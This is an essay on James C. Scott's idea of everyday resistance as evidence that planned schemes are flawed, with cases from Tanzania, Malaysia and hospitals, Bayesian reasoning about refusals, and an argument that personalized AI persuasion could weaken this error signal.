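# Everyday resistance as a sign of error, and whether personalized AI influence suppresses it

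## Planned schemes, everyday resistance and the argument about AI

Everyday resistance is quiet noncompliance by people too weak to oppose an authority openly. They work slowly, dodge inspections, pilfer, or pretend to obey orders they don't carry out. The American political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott (1936–2024) made the idea well known after fourteen months in a Malaysian village, and later wrote about the large state programmes that rural people often resisted in this way. In some of those cases, the people resisting knew something about the programme that its designers did not.

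An argument about artificial intelligence starts from there. Suppose an organisation wants to change how many people live, and can give each of them an AI system that talks through that person's objections, patiently and at any hour, until the person drops them. The scheme will meet less resistance, but if it has a flaw, its designers may have lost one way of finding out.

### High modernism and the four conditions

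Many planners of such programmes shared an outlook that Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign social life by scientific plan. He distinguished it from science. High modernists borrowed the prestige of science without its habit of doubt, and they often judged plans by their appearance, assuming that a village with straight streets and regular fields would also work well.

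Tanzania's villagization campaign, for example, began with a rural population of whom about 11 million out of 12 million lived scattered across the land at independence. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, since he saw no other way to bring them schools, hospitals, clean water and tractors. For some years he insisted that people should move only if they chose to, but in December 1973, having seen how widely they resisted, he made the move compulsory. The militia and the army provided transport and forced people to use it, and the authorities burned many old houses so that nobody could go back. Administrators liked sites beside main roads, where they could easily reach and watch the inhabitants. Roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, and from 1973 through 1975 the country had to import huge quantities of food.

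Scott's explanation is that any plan for a social order leaves things out. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production just by following the written rules exactly, because the work depends on improvisations that nobody wrote down. Tanzanian cultivators and herders had similar unwritten knowledge. They had adapted where they settled and how they moved to a harsh environment they knew very well, but the planners mistook these patterns for backwardness.

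Plans that leave things out are common, and most of them do not end like this. Scott thought that a full-fledged disaster needed four conditions together:

- administrative simplification, in which officials sort land and people into standard units that they can record and supervise;
- high-modernist confidence;
- an authoritarian state willing and able to use force on behalf of the plan;
- a society too weak to resist it, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

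Simplification is an ordinary tool of government, and public welfare depends on it as much as oppression does. Scott also did not think planners' confidence was dangerous in itself. He wrote that it could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

The weakness of society is the condition that matters most for the argument about AI. If disaster requires a society that cannot resist, then societies that could resist must have stopped or softened some schemes that would otherwise have turned out much worse. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the book's third chapter, Scott suggests how this works, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen. Sen argued that open societies prevent famines because a free press and free assembly make hunger public, so rulers learn of it, and elections give rulers a reason to act. Scott thinks representative institutions restrained high-modernist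 schemes in much the same way. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), Henry Farrell, a political scientist who writes about technology, identifies the same two functions and credits Scott with treating democracy as both a check on bureaucracy and an alternative source of information.

However, the resistance to planners that Scott describes in that chapter is mostly open and organized, through newspapers, assemblies and votes. People fall back on everyday resistance when they have none of these. Tanzanian villagers used it, and the campaign went ahead anyway. So the four conditions give good reason to think that some kind of resistance held planners back, but much weaker reason to think that foot-dragging did.

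### The argument in five premises

An error signal is an observable event that is more likely if a scheme is flawed than if it is sound. A half-tended communal field might be one. In personalized influence, the sender fits the content, timing or tone to what it knows about one person.

1. People's refusal to go along with a scheme carries information about the scheme's flaws.
2. That information, or the cost that refusal imposed, reached planners and moved them to correct the scheme.
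3. AI can end people's objections person by person.
4. AI can do this whether or not an objection is sound.
5. No other channel reports a scheme's errors as well.

The conclusion is that schemes which planners promote with such AI will keep their errors longer.

This claim is comparative, so it does not require that the errors last forever or that these schemes start out worse than others. It depends on all five premises. For example, if AI could end only mistaken objections, the people who still refused would be those with valid objections, and planners would get a clearer signal of error than before.

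No published work seems to state the whole argument. Its parts come from agrarian history, for the value and effect of refusal, experiments on persuasion, for what AI can do, and political theory, for how governments learn. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It treats government as a loop in which citizens send in demands and information, institutions process them, and citizens respond to the results. It names seven ways in which AI can weaken the loop. One is that AI-generated submissions overwhelm the agencies meant to read them. Another, the nearest to the present argument, is that people who rely on similar models express a narrower range of ideas in public. That narrowing is a side effect of many people's ordinary use of AI, though, while the five premises concern a planner who uses AI to win people over.

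Two other works are related. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who shape public preferences as AI makes persuasion cheaper, but it focuses on how divided the public becomes rather than on what the elites fail to learn. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, comes close to the conclusion above. It warns that even with a careful effort to keep AI persuasion truthful, it would be hard to avoid locking in existing biases and assumptions.

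### What each premise has going for it

A case from colonial Nyasaland, now Malawi, is a good example of refusal carrying information. British officials in the lower Shire Valley wanted farmers to build ridges to prevent soil erosion, the standard colonial remedy. The farmers resisted. According to Scott, later research showed that they were right on both economic and ecological grounds. Ridges on that sandy soil were unstable and tended to produce larger gullies in the rainy season. In the dry season, they made the soil dry out quickly, which encouraged white ants to attack crop roots.

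Scott also recalls in *Authoritarian High Modernism* that popular prejudice often thwarted doctors and public-health engineers whose new knowledge could save millions of lives. People refuse good schemes as well as bad ones, so refusal is a sign of error only to the extent that bad schemes provoke more of it than good ones. A single case like the Shire Valley cannot show how much more.

Tanzania is a difficult case for the claim that refusal moved planners to correct their schemes. Nyerere saw the resistance and responded with compulsion. Later, in the new villages, people neglected the communal fields in favour of their own plots. Officials noticed and often divided the communal field among households, making each answerable for, say, half an acre. This can be read as a retreat from communal farming, but it also let officials blame particular households, and Scott compares it to the forced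 cultivation of colonial times. In both episodes the planners learned that people were unwilling without learning that the plan was wrong.

More recent cases can be just as hard to interpret. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, recounts the end of China's "zero covid" policy. Protests against the lockdowns spread across the country in November 2022, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. On December 7, the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The economy and the administration were also under mounting strain, so it is difficult to say how much the protests contributed to the decision. Moreover, the protests were open dissent, for which everyday resistance is a substitute.

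The claims about AI rest on newer evidence. *Risks from AI persuasion* identifies personalized interaction time as the main limit on earlier persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people a good deal, but no campaign could give everybody that much personal attention. AI conversation removes much of that limit. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 48 percent of people who at first opposed a policy position supported it after a text conversation with an AI system. The figure was between 24 and 34 percent with human persuaders, who ranged from paid online crowd workers to elite debaters.

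That result supports the claim that AI can end objections one person at a time, with two reservations. First, the researchers attributed the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it could deliver quickly, so the experiments are not evidence that *personalized* influence as such is powerful. Second, the 48 percent figure measures stated opinions, whereas everyday resistance is behaviour. AI can also change behaviour, and in the same researchers' final study it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that brief conversations with AI can change political behaviour too, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match. A villager might be persuaded that the communal field is a good idea and still spend the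 day working on his own plot.

AI may be able to talk people out of good objections as easily as bad ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives one reason to think so. It argues that AI can fit persuasive strategies to specific individuals and groups, and that the model that best predicts what a person believes is the one best placed to change it. This kind of persuasion relies on knowledge of the listener, which is equally useful against true and false beliefs. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle the question, because the debaters had chosen the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and nobody tested the AI with a deliberately weak case.

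An AI system can make sound objections disappear without lying. If it takes its facts from the planner, it can repeat the planner's mistakes, and it may do so more fluently than the farmer can describe his soil.

AI may weaken the last premise, that no other channel reports errors as well as everyday resistance does. Scott used "legibility" to describe how a state makes its population readable by reducing it to standard measures. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) takes up this idea and proposes that language models could make human meaning readable at scale with less of that reduction. A system that can discuss ridges with every farmer in a valley can also record what each says about sand and white ants. But planners might not read the record, and people might not speak frankly to a system the planners had sent. Farrell considers it an open question whether language models will worsen or relieve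 the problems Scott described.

### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

History gives little support to the idea that a planner who cares about people's welfare can safely use AI to persuade them. Scott studied "well-intended schemes", and he describes Nyerere as a dictator, "albeit a rather benevolent one". Juma Mwapachu, an official who took charge of forced settlement in one district, explained that the state had to act as a father who ensures that his people choose a better life. Nyerere was dismayed to learn how brutal the moves had been, yet did not call off the campaign. He wanted farmers to prosper, but that did not help him know which land would bear crops year after year.

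Some people who want AI to do good have a similar worry. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose AI systems that actively support human flourishing. They warn that such a system could become paternalistic if it contained hidden value judgements, pushed users toward a narrow set of values and justified the pushing as benevolent. Their remedy is to let individuals and communities choose the goals, which they call consented guidance, as opposed to "technocratic imposition". This helps settle whose goals the system serves, but it does less to prevent errors about how to achieve them. A farmer may freely ask for help with his yield, and the system may recommend ridges based on the best official advice, but on sandy soil he will still get gullies.

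AI influence might avoid the force used in the historical schemes, which counts in its favour. Nyerere's first policy was persuasion; he said that the task of leaders was to "explain, encourage, and participate". Force followed when persuasion failed. If a patient adviser had won over every family, there might have been no soldiers and no burned houses. Scott counts force among the necessary conditions of a full disaster, so his disasters cannot simply serve as a forecast for AI influence. The argument about AI supports the more modest prediction that, with the same planners and maps, most of the new villages would still have stood on land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, and fewer people would have refused to go there.

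## What everyday resistance is

The Tanzanian villagers who neglected the communal fields did not say they were protesting. The lessons we can draw from behaviour like this depend on what kind of behaviour it is.

### Scott's definition

In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), Scott defines lower-class resistance among peasants as any act by members of the class "intended either to mitigate or to deny claims" that superior classes make on them, or to advance their own claims. Peasants claim work, land, charity and respect from landlords and the state, who claim rent, taxes and deference from them.

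This definition covers riots as well as deliberately slow work. Resistance is *everyday* because of its manner, which Scott describes as quiet, disguised, anonymous and often undeclared. It can still be violent. His examples include foot-dragging, pilfering, false compliance (pretending to obey), feigned ignorance, desertion, arson, sabotage and even murder.

The definition depends on intention, so an act that fails or backfires still counts. But people who fear punishment hide their intentions, so Scott has to infer them. He infers resistance when evasion is an established pattern, popular culture treats it as just, and domination leaves few other options. This is a reasonable test for a whole village, but it is little help in deciding whether one farmer who arrives late one morning is resisting or has overslept.

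The claims being resisted must come from a stronger party, one that dominates the public use of power. A poor peasant who secretly harvests another poor peasant's grain is not resisting anyone. But the resister need not be poor. Scott also counts landowners who split up their titles and bribe officials to escape a land reform, because the state is stronger than they are.

Resistance of this kind needs no organization, although it usually needs some cooperation. A slave who pilfers depends on the silence of other slaves.

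### The village study

Scott had worked out much of this in a Malaysian village he gave the pseudonym Sedaka. *Weapons of the Weak* (Scott, 1985) describes this community of seventy households in the main rice-growing area of Kedah, where he did fieldwork between 1978 and 1980. Farmers there had begun growing two rice crops a year in 1972, within a large irrigation scheme. Combine-harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work available to smallholders and landless labourers. Rich villagers got richer, while poor villagers stayed poor or became poorer.

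The larger farmers and landlords now needed their neighbours less. Thought Provokers' *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak* quotes passages from the book in which they hire machines in place of villagers, raise rents, dismiss tenants and cut back on charity. Scott later told the resistance scholar Stellan Vinthagen, in *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020), that the poor fought back by trying to stop the mechanisation of the harvest, stealing small things from the rich, and doing what they could to shame them.

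The book is a less direct source on planned schemes than one might expect, because Scott chose to study relations between rich and poor villagers and left the state out except where it affected those relations. He also praised the irrigation authority's officials for their learning and candour. The labourers complained that the machines had taken their work, not that they harvested badly. Planners who care about people's welfare should want to hear this complaint, but it is about who loses from a scheme, whereas the farmers of the Shire Valley knew that the ridges would not do what the officials expected.

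### The tithe

Villagers in Sedaka did resist the state over the Islamic tithe, or *zakat*, a tenth of the gross harvest that farmers pay in kind. Until 1960 they paid it locally and voluntarily. The provincial authorities then centralized the tithe and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Almost everyone in the village opposed the new system, and Scott had little trouble learning how they evaded it:

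- Some cultivators, particularly smallholders and tenants, refused to register their land.
- Others registered but understated their acreage or their crop.
- Some then delivered less rice than even the false declaration required.
- The rice they handed over was the worst they had. It might be damp or sprouted, or mixed with straw and stones to make up the weight.

Evasions like these compound. A hypothetical farmer who registers half his land, declares two-thirds of the crop on it and delivers 55 percent of the tithe due on that amount pays about 18 percent of the legal tithe. In a local sample that Scott thought was probably representative, deliveries averaged less than one-fifth of the legal 10 percent, or under 2 percent of the harvest.

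Nobody rioted, demonstrated or sent a petition. The authorities had no organization to ban and no leaders to arrest. They could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of farmers, but the ruling party was competing for Muslim votes and judged that prosecutions would do it too much political harm. In the interview with Vinthagen, Scott called Malaysia's elections "fake" because nobody imagined that the ruling party could lose, but a party that is sure of winning may still prefer not to alienate its rural supporters. Once evasion had become customary, the rules were also harder for any later government to enforce.

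Scott argues that the villagers had principled reasons for resisting the tithe, as well as wanting to keep their rice. Growers of other crops, landlords who did not farm, businessmen and officials all paid no tithe, and not one sack of grain had come back to the village for its poor. Most villagers also kept giving private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers, which they probably would not have done if they had cared only about losing grain.

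The gifts show that villagers were willing to give rice away. They are weaker evidence about why people evaded the tax, since a gift to a neighbour or labourer can bring help and goodwill in return, while the official tithe brought nothing. In any case, indignant and greedy farmers would both have delivered bad rice, so the officials who received it could not have told them apart.

If resistance is supposed to correct bad policies, the villagers' success also had a drawback, because people who can escape most of a tax have less reason to demand its repeal. Scott (1987), in *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, observes that it was safer for the villagers to undermine the tithe in practice while leaving it in place in name. He compares the Malaysian case with that of French peasants, who evaded the Christian tithe for more than three centuries. Their evasion kept the tithe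 just about tolerable, but it took the French Revolution to end it.

### Protest, exit, shirking and crime

Scott distinguishes everyday resistance from open protest by comparing actions that have the same goal. Peasants who want land can settle on it a few at a time, often at night, or invade it publicly and claim a right to it. Soldiers who want a war to end can desert or mutiny. He thinks the choice between quiet and open resistance is often tactical. Slave uprisings in the American South before the Civil War invariably ended in death, so it made sense for slaves to prefer flight, pilfering and slow work. If repression eases, the same people may resist openly.

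Civil disobedience also involves breaking rules, but people do it publicly to draw attention to a law or policy they want to change. A hunger strike fails if nobody notices it, whereas a poacher hopes to go unnoticed. Scott compares most everyday resisters to people who dislike a law and find it more convenient to evade it, or bribe their way around it, than to change it.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when a firm or other organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Either can alert managers that something is wrong, and voice can also explain what it is. Desertion and flight are kinds of exit. The farmer who delivers damp rice has neither left nor complained, and he may look like a dutiful taxpayer in the official books, so officials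 may not notice his resistance the way a manager notices customers leaving. Scott suggests that studying such disguises would show what happens to voice under domination, where people mutter instead of speaking clearly and secretly fail to comply instead of confronting anyone.

Everyday resistance is hard to distinguish from ordinary shirking and crime because the acts can be identical. A labourer may work slowly because he resents the landlord or because he is tired. Scott looks for a shared sense of injustice, and his best example is poaching, probably the most popular crime in England between 1650 and 1850. Country people had long taken game, firewood and turf under customary rights. When the law made these things someone else's property, people kept taking them, and could do so only because their neighbours would not give evidence against them. So whether someone is a resister or a thief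 depends partly on what the neighbours think, which is hard for officials to find out. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's work, lists the difference between resistance and survival strategies among the topics needing more research.

### Hidden transcripts

Scott uses the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinates say about the powerful when the powerful cannot hear. In public, slaves, tenants and workers say roughly what their masters, landlords and bosses expect. The poor of Sedaka conformed carefully in public, but in private they gossiped about the rich and gave them rude nicknames. Scott had to keep quiet so often during his fieldwork that he noticed he was developing a hidden transcript of his own.

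Parts of a hidden transcript reach the powerful, usually in disguise. In the "Captain Swing" disturbances of the 1830s, English farm labourers came at night, disguised and carrying torches, and insisted that threshing machines be destroyed. They made their demand clear and hid only their identities. In trickster tales such as those about Brer Rabbit, the teller is known but the meaning is veiled. People also test what they can say openly. If one bold person says something slightly forbidden and nobody punishes it, others will say it too, and the limit on what can be said openly will shift.

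Hidden transcripts matter to the argument about error because they contain people's reasons for resisting. A half-tended field shows at most that people are unwilling to tend it, but in a neighbour's house they may explain that the soil is wrong for the crop.

But the conversation can be slanted too. The poor in Sedaka praised older customs of tenancy and labour that, Scott thought, they would probably not have praised ten years earlier. He believed they remembered the customs accurately but dwelt on the ones that had benefited them. People can also sound more content than they are. Villagers would say that protesting against the combine-harvesters made no difference. Scott cautions in *Weapons of the Weak* that resigning oneself to something is different from thinking it legitimate, though both may produce the same daily compliance.

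### Acts that people hide

Most everyday resisters would rather the authorities noticed nothing, so it is odd to describe their resistance as a message to the authorities. A poacher may even pretend to be devoted to the landowner whose rabbits he is taking. Arsonists and saboteurs do sometimes mean to send a signal, but they hide who they are. Officials often keep quiet about resistance too, because reporting widespread evasion would mean admitting that their policy is unpopular and their authority weak.

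Something can be a sign of error without anyone intending it as a message, just as smoke is a sign of fire. Thousands of small evasions can show up in totals even when each one goes unseen. Scott suggests that historians look for falling grain deliveries from particular districts, unexplained declines in livestock, unmet conscription quotas, population movements that may indicate flight, and landowners' complaints about shirking.

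Desertion from the Confederate army in the American Civil War is a dramatic example. The historian Armstead Robinson estimated that as many as 250,000 men deserted or avoided conscription. Many were poor white farmers from the hills who had little stake in slavery. Their families faced a subsistence crisis in 1862, and the law exempted many plantation owners' sons from service. The farmers called the war "a rich man's war and a poor man's fight". Nobody organized the desertions, but in Robinson's account they were decisive in the Confederate defeat at Antietam and in eastern Tennessee.

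A total like this measures the scale of unwillingness but not the reasons for it. A count of missing soldiers does not distinguish men who went home to feed their families from men who were angry about the exemptions, and a government might want to respond differently to each. Totals also reveal changes better than steady levels. Scott warns that slow, grinding background resistance is likely to go unnoticed, presumably because it looks normal.

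Resisters may also falsify the figures that would reveal their resistance. In Sedaka, one could detect tithe evasion only by comparing tithe receipts with actual yields, which farmers understated. In Hungary under forced crop deliveries, an estimated 1.3 million acres of farmland had vanished from the records by 1954, so an official who trusted those records would have concluded that the country had less farmland than it did.

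False compliance can mislead planners even more badly. Suppose officials order farmers to adopt a new planting method that works poorly, and the farmers protect themselves by pretending to adopt it while planting as they always have. If the harvest is good, the officials will credit the new method and may extend it to the next district.

### Critics and replies

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod (1990) says in *The Romance of Resistance* that scholars of resistance, including herself in some earlier work, tend to romanticize it by treating every act of resistance as a sign that a system of power is ineffective and that the human spirit refuses to be dominated. She would rather use resistance as a "diagnostic of power", a way to find out what kinds of power people live under.

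Abu-Lughod's evidence comes from the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin group in Egypt's Western Desert with whom she began living in the late 1970s. Young men disappeared into the desert with the herds to escape conscription, and people swapped advice on avoiding taxes and deceiving officials. These acts corresponded to the ways the Egyptian state was trying to absorb the Bedouins. Women's resistance revealed other kinds of power. One old woman described how her family had tried to marry her to a cousin some sixty years earlier. She ate nothing for twelve days and covered herself in the black dye that her cousin's relatives needed for the couple's tent. The wedding never took place. Abu-Lughod uses such stories to show how much of the older men's power lay in their control over marriage.

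Resisting one power can also draw people into another. Younger women defied their elders by buying lingerie and cosmetics, and they wanted husbands who could pay for such things. This made them depend more on their husbands' money and on the wider Egyptian economy. Abu-Lughod asks whether some modern forms of power seem so attractive that people resist them less readily. She finds some evidence of this, but she also sees new resistance to them, such as growing interest in the Islamic movement.

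On her account, resistance shows where an authority puts pressure on people. This does not show that the authority has made a mistake, since people may dodge a sensible tax as eagerly as a foolish one. Her question about attractive forms of power also gives a reason to doubt the opposite inference. If people resist pleasant kinds of control less, a lack of resistance is not good evidence that a scheme is serving them well.

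In *Everyday metaphors of power*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (1990) objects that studies of power and resistance all depend on a distinction between persuading and coercing. He argues that this distinction comes from our everyday idea of a person as a mind that others can persuade and a body that they can force. The villagers of Sedaka seem to fit this picture well, since they obeyed outwardly and disagreed inwardly. Mitchell thinks the picture is too narrow for modern domination, because economic and social practices now sustain much of it without anyone having to impose it afresh. For example, a man with no land has to look for wages every morning, whether or not anyone has persuaded or threatened him.

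If Mitchell is right, power shapes hidden transcripts too, because people form even their private opinions within the arrangements that dominate them. Scott gave Vinthagen a partial answer to this when he discussed the philosopher Michel Foucault, who also saw power as dispersed throughout everyday life. Scott said that if power permeates everything, nobody has a position from which to resist. The villagers who put stones in the tithe rice evidently had one, but this does not show that they could see equally clearly every arrangement that harmed them.

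Scott also narrowed his own claims. Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott's Domination and the Arts of Resistance* reproduces a passage in which he regrets using the word "hegemony", which usually means rule that people help to sustain by accepting its ideas. He says he should have written "domination", because hegemony hardly applies to slavery, serfdom or dictatorship, and only marginally to the peasants of Sedaka. This makes his findings harder to extend to AI, because most of his evidence is about people the powerful had coerced but not convinced, while the argument about AI is about people who may end up convinced.

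He was also cautious about how much everyday resistance achieves. In a passage that Thought Provokers quotes, he says it would be "a grave mistake" to romanticize the weapons of the weak too much, since they are unlikely to affect exploitation more than marginally. Yet he writes in the preface to the same book that many thousands of such acts may make "an utter shambles" of policies from the capital. The difference is partly due to how many people resist and how much the stronger party needs them. The Confederacy could not fight without soldiers, whereas Sedaka's large farmers could bring in the rice without most of the labourers once they had combine-harvesters.

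## When refusal is evidence that a scheme is wrong

A planner can conclude from people's refusal that a scheme is wrong only if he knows what would count as wrong and has some reason to think people refuse flawed schemes more often than sound ones.

### Three kinds of error

A scheme can fail to achieve its own aim. British officials in the Shire Valley wanted to protect the soil, but their ridges tended to wash it away. A scheme can also achieve its aim but burden some people unfairly, like the Malaysian tithe that rice growers paid while landlords and officials paid nothing. Or the people living under a scheme may not accept its aim. Bedouin men who disappeared into the desert to escape conscription did not want to help the Egyptian army fill its ranks, however efficiently and fairly it did so.

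Refusal is only indirect evidence that a scheme fails at its own aim. Whether ridges hold depends on the soil, and a farmer's refusal bears on this only if he knows something about the soil that the officials don't. His refusal is usually better evidence if he gives up after watching the ridges collapse over two rainy seasons than if he refuses before anyone has built one, when he can only predict what will happen.

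Refusal is more direct evidence of a burden, because people know better than anyone else what a scheme demands of them. Whether the burden is unfair also depends on how the scheme's burdens and benefits are shared, and looking at who refuses can help a planner judge this. If 300 out of 1,000 households refuse and nearly all of them are tenants, the scheme probably burdens tenants in a way that it doesn't burden owners. However, the people with the heaviest burden may be too dependent or too frightened to refuse, so a planner who looks only at refusals could miss them.

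If people reject a scheme's aim, their refusal is close to being what makes the scheme wrong, rather than just evidence that it is wrong. But refusal doesn't always mean that people reject the aim. A villager who stays away from the communal field might object to communal farming, or he might approve of it and hope that his neighbours will do the work. The planner also has to decide whose acceptance matters, and sometimes the whole dispute is about that.

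### Popper, Dewey and Anderson

Several philosophers have argued that planners need the objections of the people they plan for. Karl Popper did so in chapter 9 of *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), where he criticised what he called Utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. So large a project inconveniences many people for years. Popper thought that the planner would have to ignore many complaints, and would suppress reasonable criticism along with the unreasonable.

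The planner in this argument can be sincere. As people make sacrifices for a blueprint, they become attached to it, and powerful interests come to depend on its success. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time and adjust it as they go. Their mistakes are small enough to admit, and he hoped politicians working this way might even begin to look for them.

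Popper's preference also makes refusal easier to interpret, though he doesn't discuss it in these terms. Tanzania's campaign changed where people lived and how they farmed at the same time, so a family that refused to move could have been objecting to either. If officials had changed only one thing, they would have had a better idea of what people were refusing.

Popper also denied that there is any rational method for determining a society's ultimate aim, and he expected Utopian planners who disagreed about it to end up using force. If he was right, planners can't dismiss people who reject their aim as merely misinformed. He also expected ideals to change during a long project. People may accept an aim when the work starts and no longer want it twenty years later, so early enthusiasm is poor evidence that the scheme is still welcome.

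The American philosopher John Dewey argued against government by experts by comparing citizens to people who wear shoes. The wearer knows best that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve, and would no longer have the knowledge that public decisions require.

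The comparison works well for judging a scheme's burdens, but less well for judging whether the scheme achieves its aim. A shoe may pinch because the shoemaker measured badly, because it is new, or because a doctor designed it to correct the foot, and the wearer can't tell which from the pain alone. A comfortable shoe can also damage a foot for years without the wearer complaining.

Dewey valued voting mainly because people who have to win a majority must first discuss, consult and persuade. In such a discussion, a person whose shoe pinches can say where. If he just takes the shoe off when nobody is looking, the shoemaker may never learn that it pinched, or would have to guess where. Dewey's argument therefore supports open complaint more strongly than it supports everyday resistance.

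In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops Dewey's view and compares it with two mathematical accounts of why groups can make good decisions. The Condorcet jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Diversity Trumps Ability theorem gives conditions under which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. Anderson prefers Dewey's account because it better explains the value of varied participants, discussion alongside voting, and feedback such as periodic elections and protests. Dewey's account treats a policy as an experiment, and dissent helps a society learn how well it is working.

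In her case study, community forestry groups in South Asia learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. Counting objections can mislead, because a group that silences some members will hear few complaints from them, however badly its rules work for them.

*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* adds a reason to care about objections that turn out to be mistaken. It criticises theories that judge democracy by whether it reaches the correct answer, because they tend to treat lasting dissent as one side's error. People who keep disagreeing may instead draw attention to an issue that nobody yet understands well. For example, a farmer's wrong prediction about ridges might lead a planner to discover that nobody had tested the soil.

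These arguments make a good case for letting people object, but they don't show how much a planner should change his mind when someone refuses. Some arithmetic helps with that.

### From one refusal to a thousand

Suppose a scheme covers 1,000 households and has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, 30 percent of households will refuse to take part, compared with 10 percent if it is sound. A refusal is therefore three times as likely under a flawed scheme as under a sound one (30 divided by 10), and this number is called its likelihood ratio.

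A 20 percent chance of a flaw is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When one household refuses, the planner multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 (3 to 4) equal a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. So one refusal more than doubles the chance of a flaw, but the scheme is still more likely to be sound. Cooperation is weaker evidence in the other direction. A household is 70 percent likely to cooperate with a flawed scheme and 90 percent likely to cooperate with a sound one, so one cooperating household lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 to about 16 percent.

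When all 1,000 households decide independently, the planner should expect about 300 refusals if the scheme is flawed and about 100 if it is sound. Chance will rarely move either count by more than 30, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With 187 refusals, the scheme would be slightly more likely sound than flawed. With 188, the odds would be about three to one that it was flawed, and with 200, more than ten million to one.

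Nobody should trust odds like that for a real scheme, partly because a planner seldom knows how many households would refuse a sound one. If the true figure were 25 percent instead of 10, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and one refusal would raise the chance of a flaw from 20 to 23 percent. He may be guessing at the figure unless he has a comparison group to estimate it from.

The planner also has to ask which flaw the refusals are evidence of. Suppose farmers refuse to build ridges because the digging takes weeks that they need for other work. They would refuse as often on clay, where ridges might hold, as on sand, where ridges collapse. Their refusals would have a high likelihood ratio for the scheme demanding too much work, but a ratio of 1 for the ridges failing. Even 300 refusals would leave him as uncertain as before about whether the soil could hold ridges.

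### When refusals share a source

The other problem is that the calculation assumes households decide independently. Once we know whether the scheme is flawed, learning one household's decision should not help us predict another's. This is rarely true, because neighbours talk to each other. It is especially doubtful for everyday resistance, since resisters rely on each other's silence.

A false rumour that the army will conscript anyone who registers for the scheme might have a 10 percent chance of spreading, whether the scheme is flawed or sound. If it spreads, about 300 households will refuse in either case. The planner observes 300 refusals. A flawed scheme would have produced about that number with or without the rumour, but a sound scheme would have done so only if the rumour spread. The 300 refusals together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, and the chance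 of a flaw is about 71 percent.

This is far below ten million to one. All 1,000 households together provide little more evidence than two independent refusals, which would have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. If the rumour had a 50 percent chance of spreading, the ratio would fall to 2 and the chance of a flaw to 33 percent. The planner would then learn less from 300 refusals than from one independent refusal.

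A shared story can still be good evidence if it starts with something that happened. Perhaps one family tried the ridges, lost its crop and told everyone else. The story is then about as good evidence as that family's experience, and the other refusals mostly show how widely it spread. Those refusals add more evidence if each family checked its own field before deciding. A planner who hears that a whole village has refused should try to find out where the story began, which may be more useful than an exact count of refusals.

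### Nurses and barcode scanners

Hospitals offer an unusually well-documented case of people working around a scheme whose aim they share. In a barcode medication system, the nurse scans a code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the computer warns her if they don't match the prescription. The system is supposed to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, examined how staff at five American hospitals used barcode systems for giving medication between 2003 and 2006. They followed nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed computer records. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Scanning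 a copy completes the record but doesn't confirm which patient is in the bed.

Someone who saw only the copied barcodes might conclude that the nurses were careless. The researchers found 31 probable causes, and many of them were problems with the system or with the way the hospital had fitted it into the work:

- Patients had chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands.
- Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor, where they couldn't see the warnings.
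- The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40-milligram tablet.
- Some drug barcodes were unreadable because a label covered them. The label reminded staff to scan the barcode.

Koppel and colleagues concluded that none of the workarounds was malicious. Nurses sometimes skipped scanning the wristband because they didn't want to wake a sleeping patient, or because someone needed a drug urgently.

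These workarounds are good evidence that the system was failing at its own aim. Nurses want patients to get the right drugs, so opposition to that aim doesn't explain the workarounds, and they see problems at the bedside that a designer can't see from an office. Their reasons were also partly independent, since a torn wristband in one ward has nothing to do with a dead battery in another. But Koppel and colleagues suspected that staff had come to regard some workarounds as "best practices", and a nurse who learns a workaround from her colleagues doesn't add independent evidence of the problem it was meant to solve.

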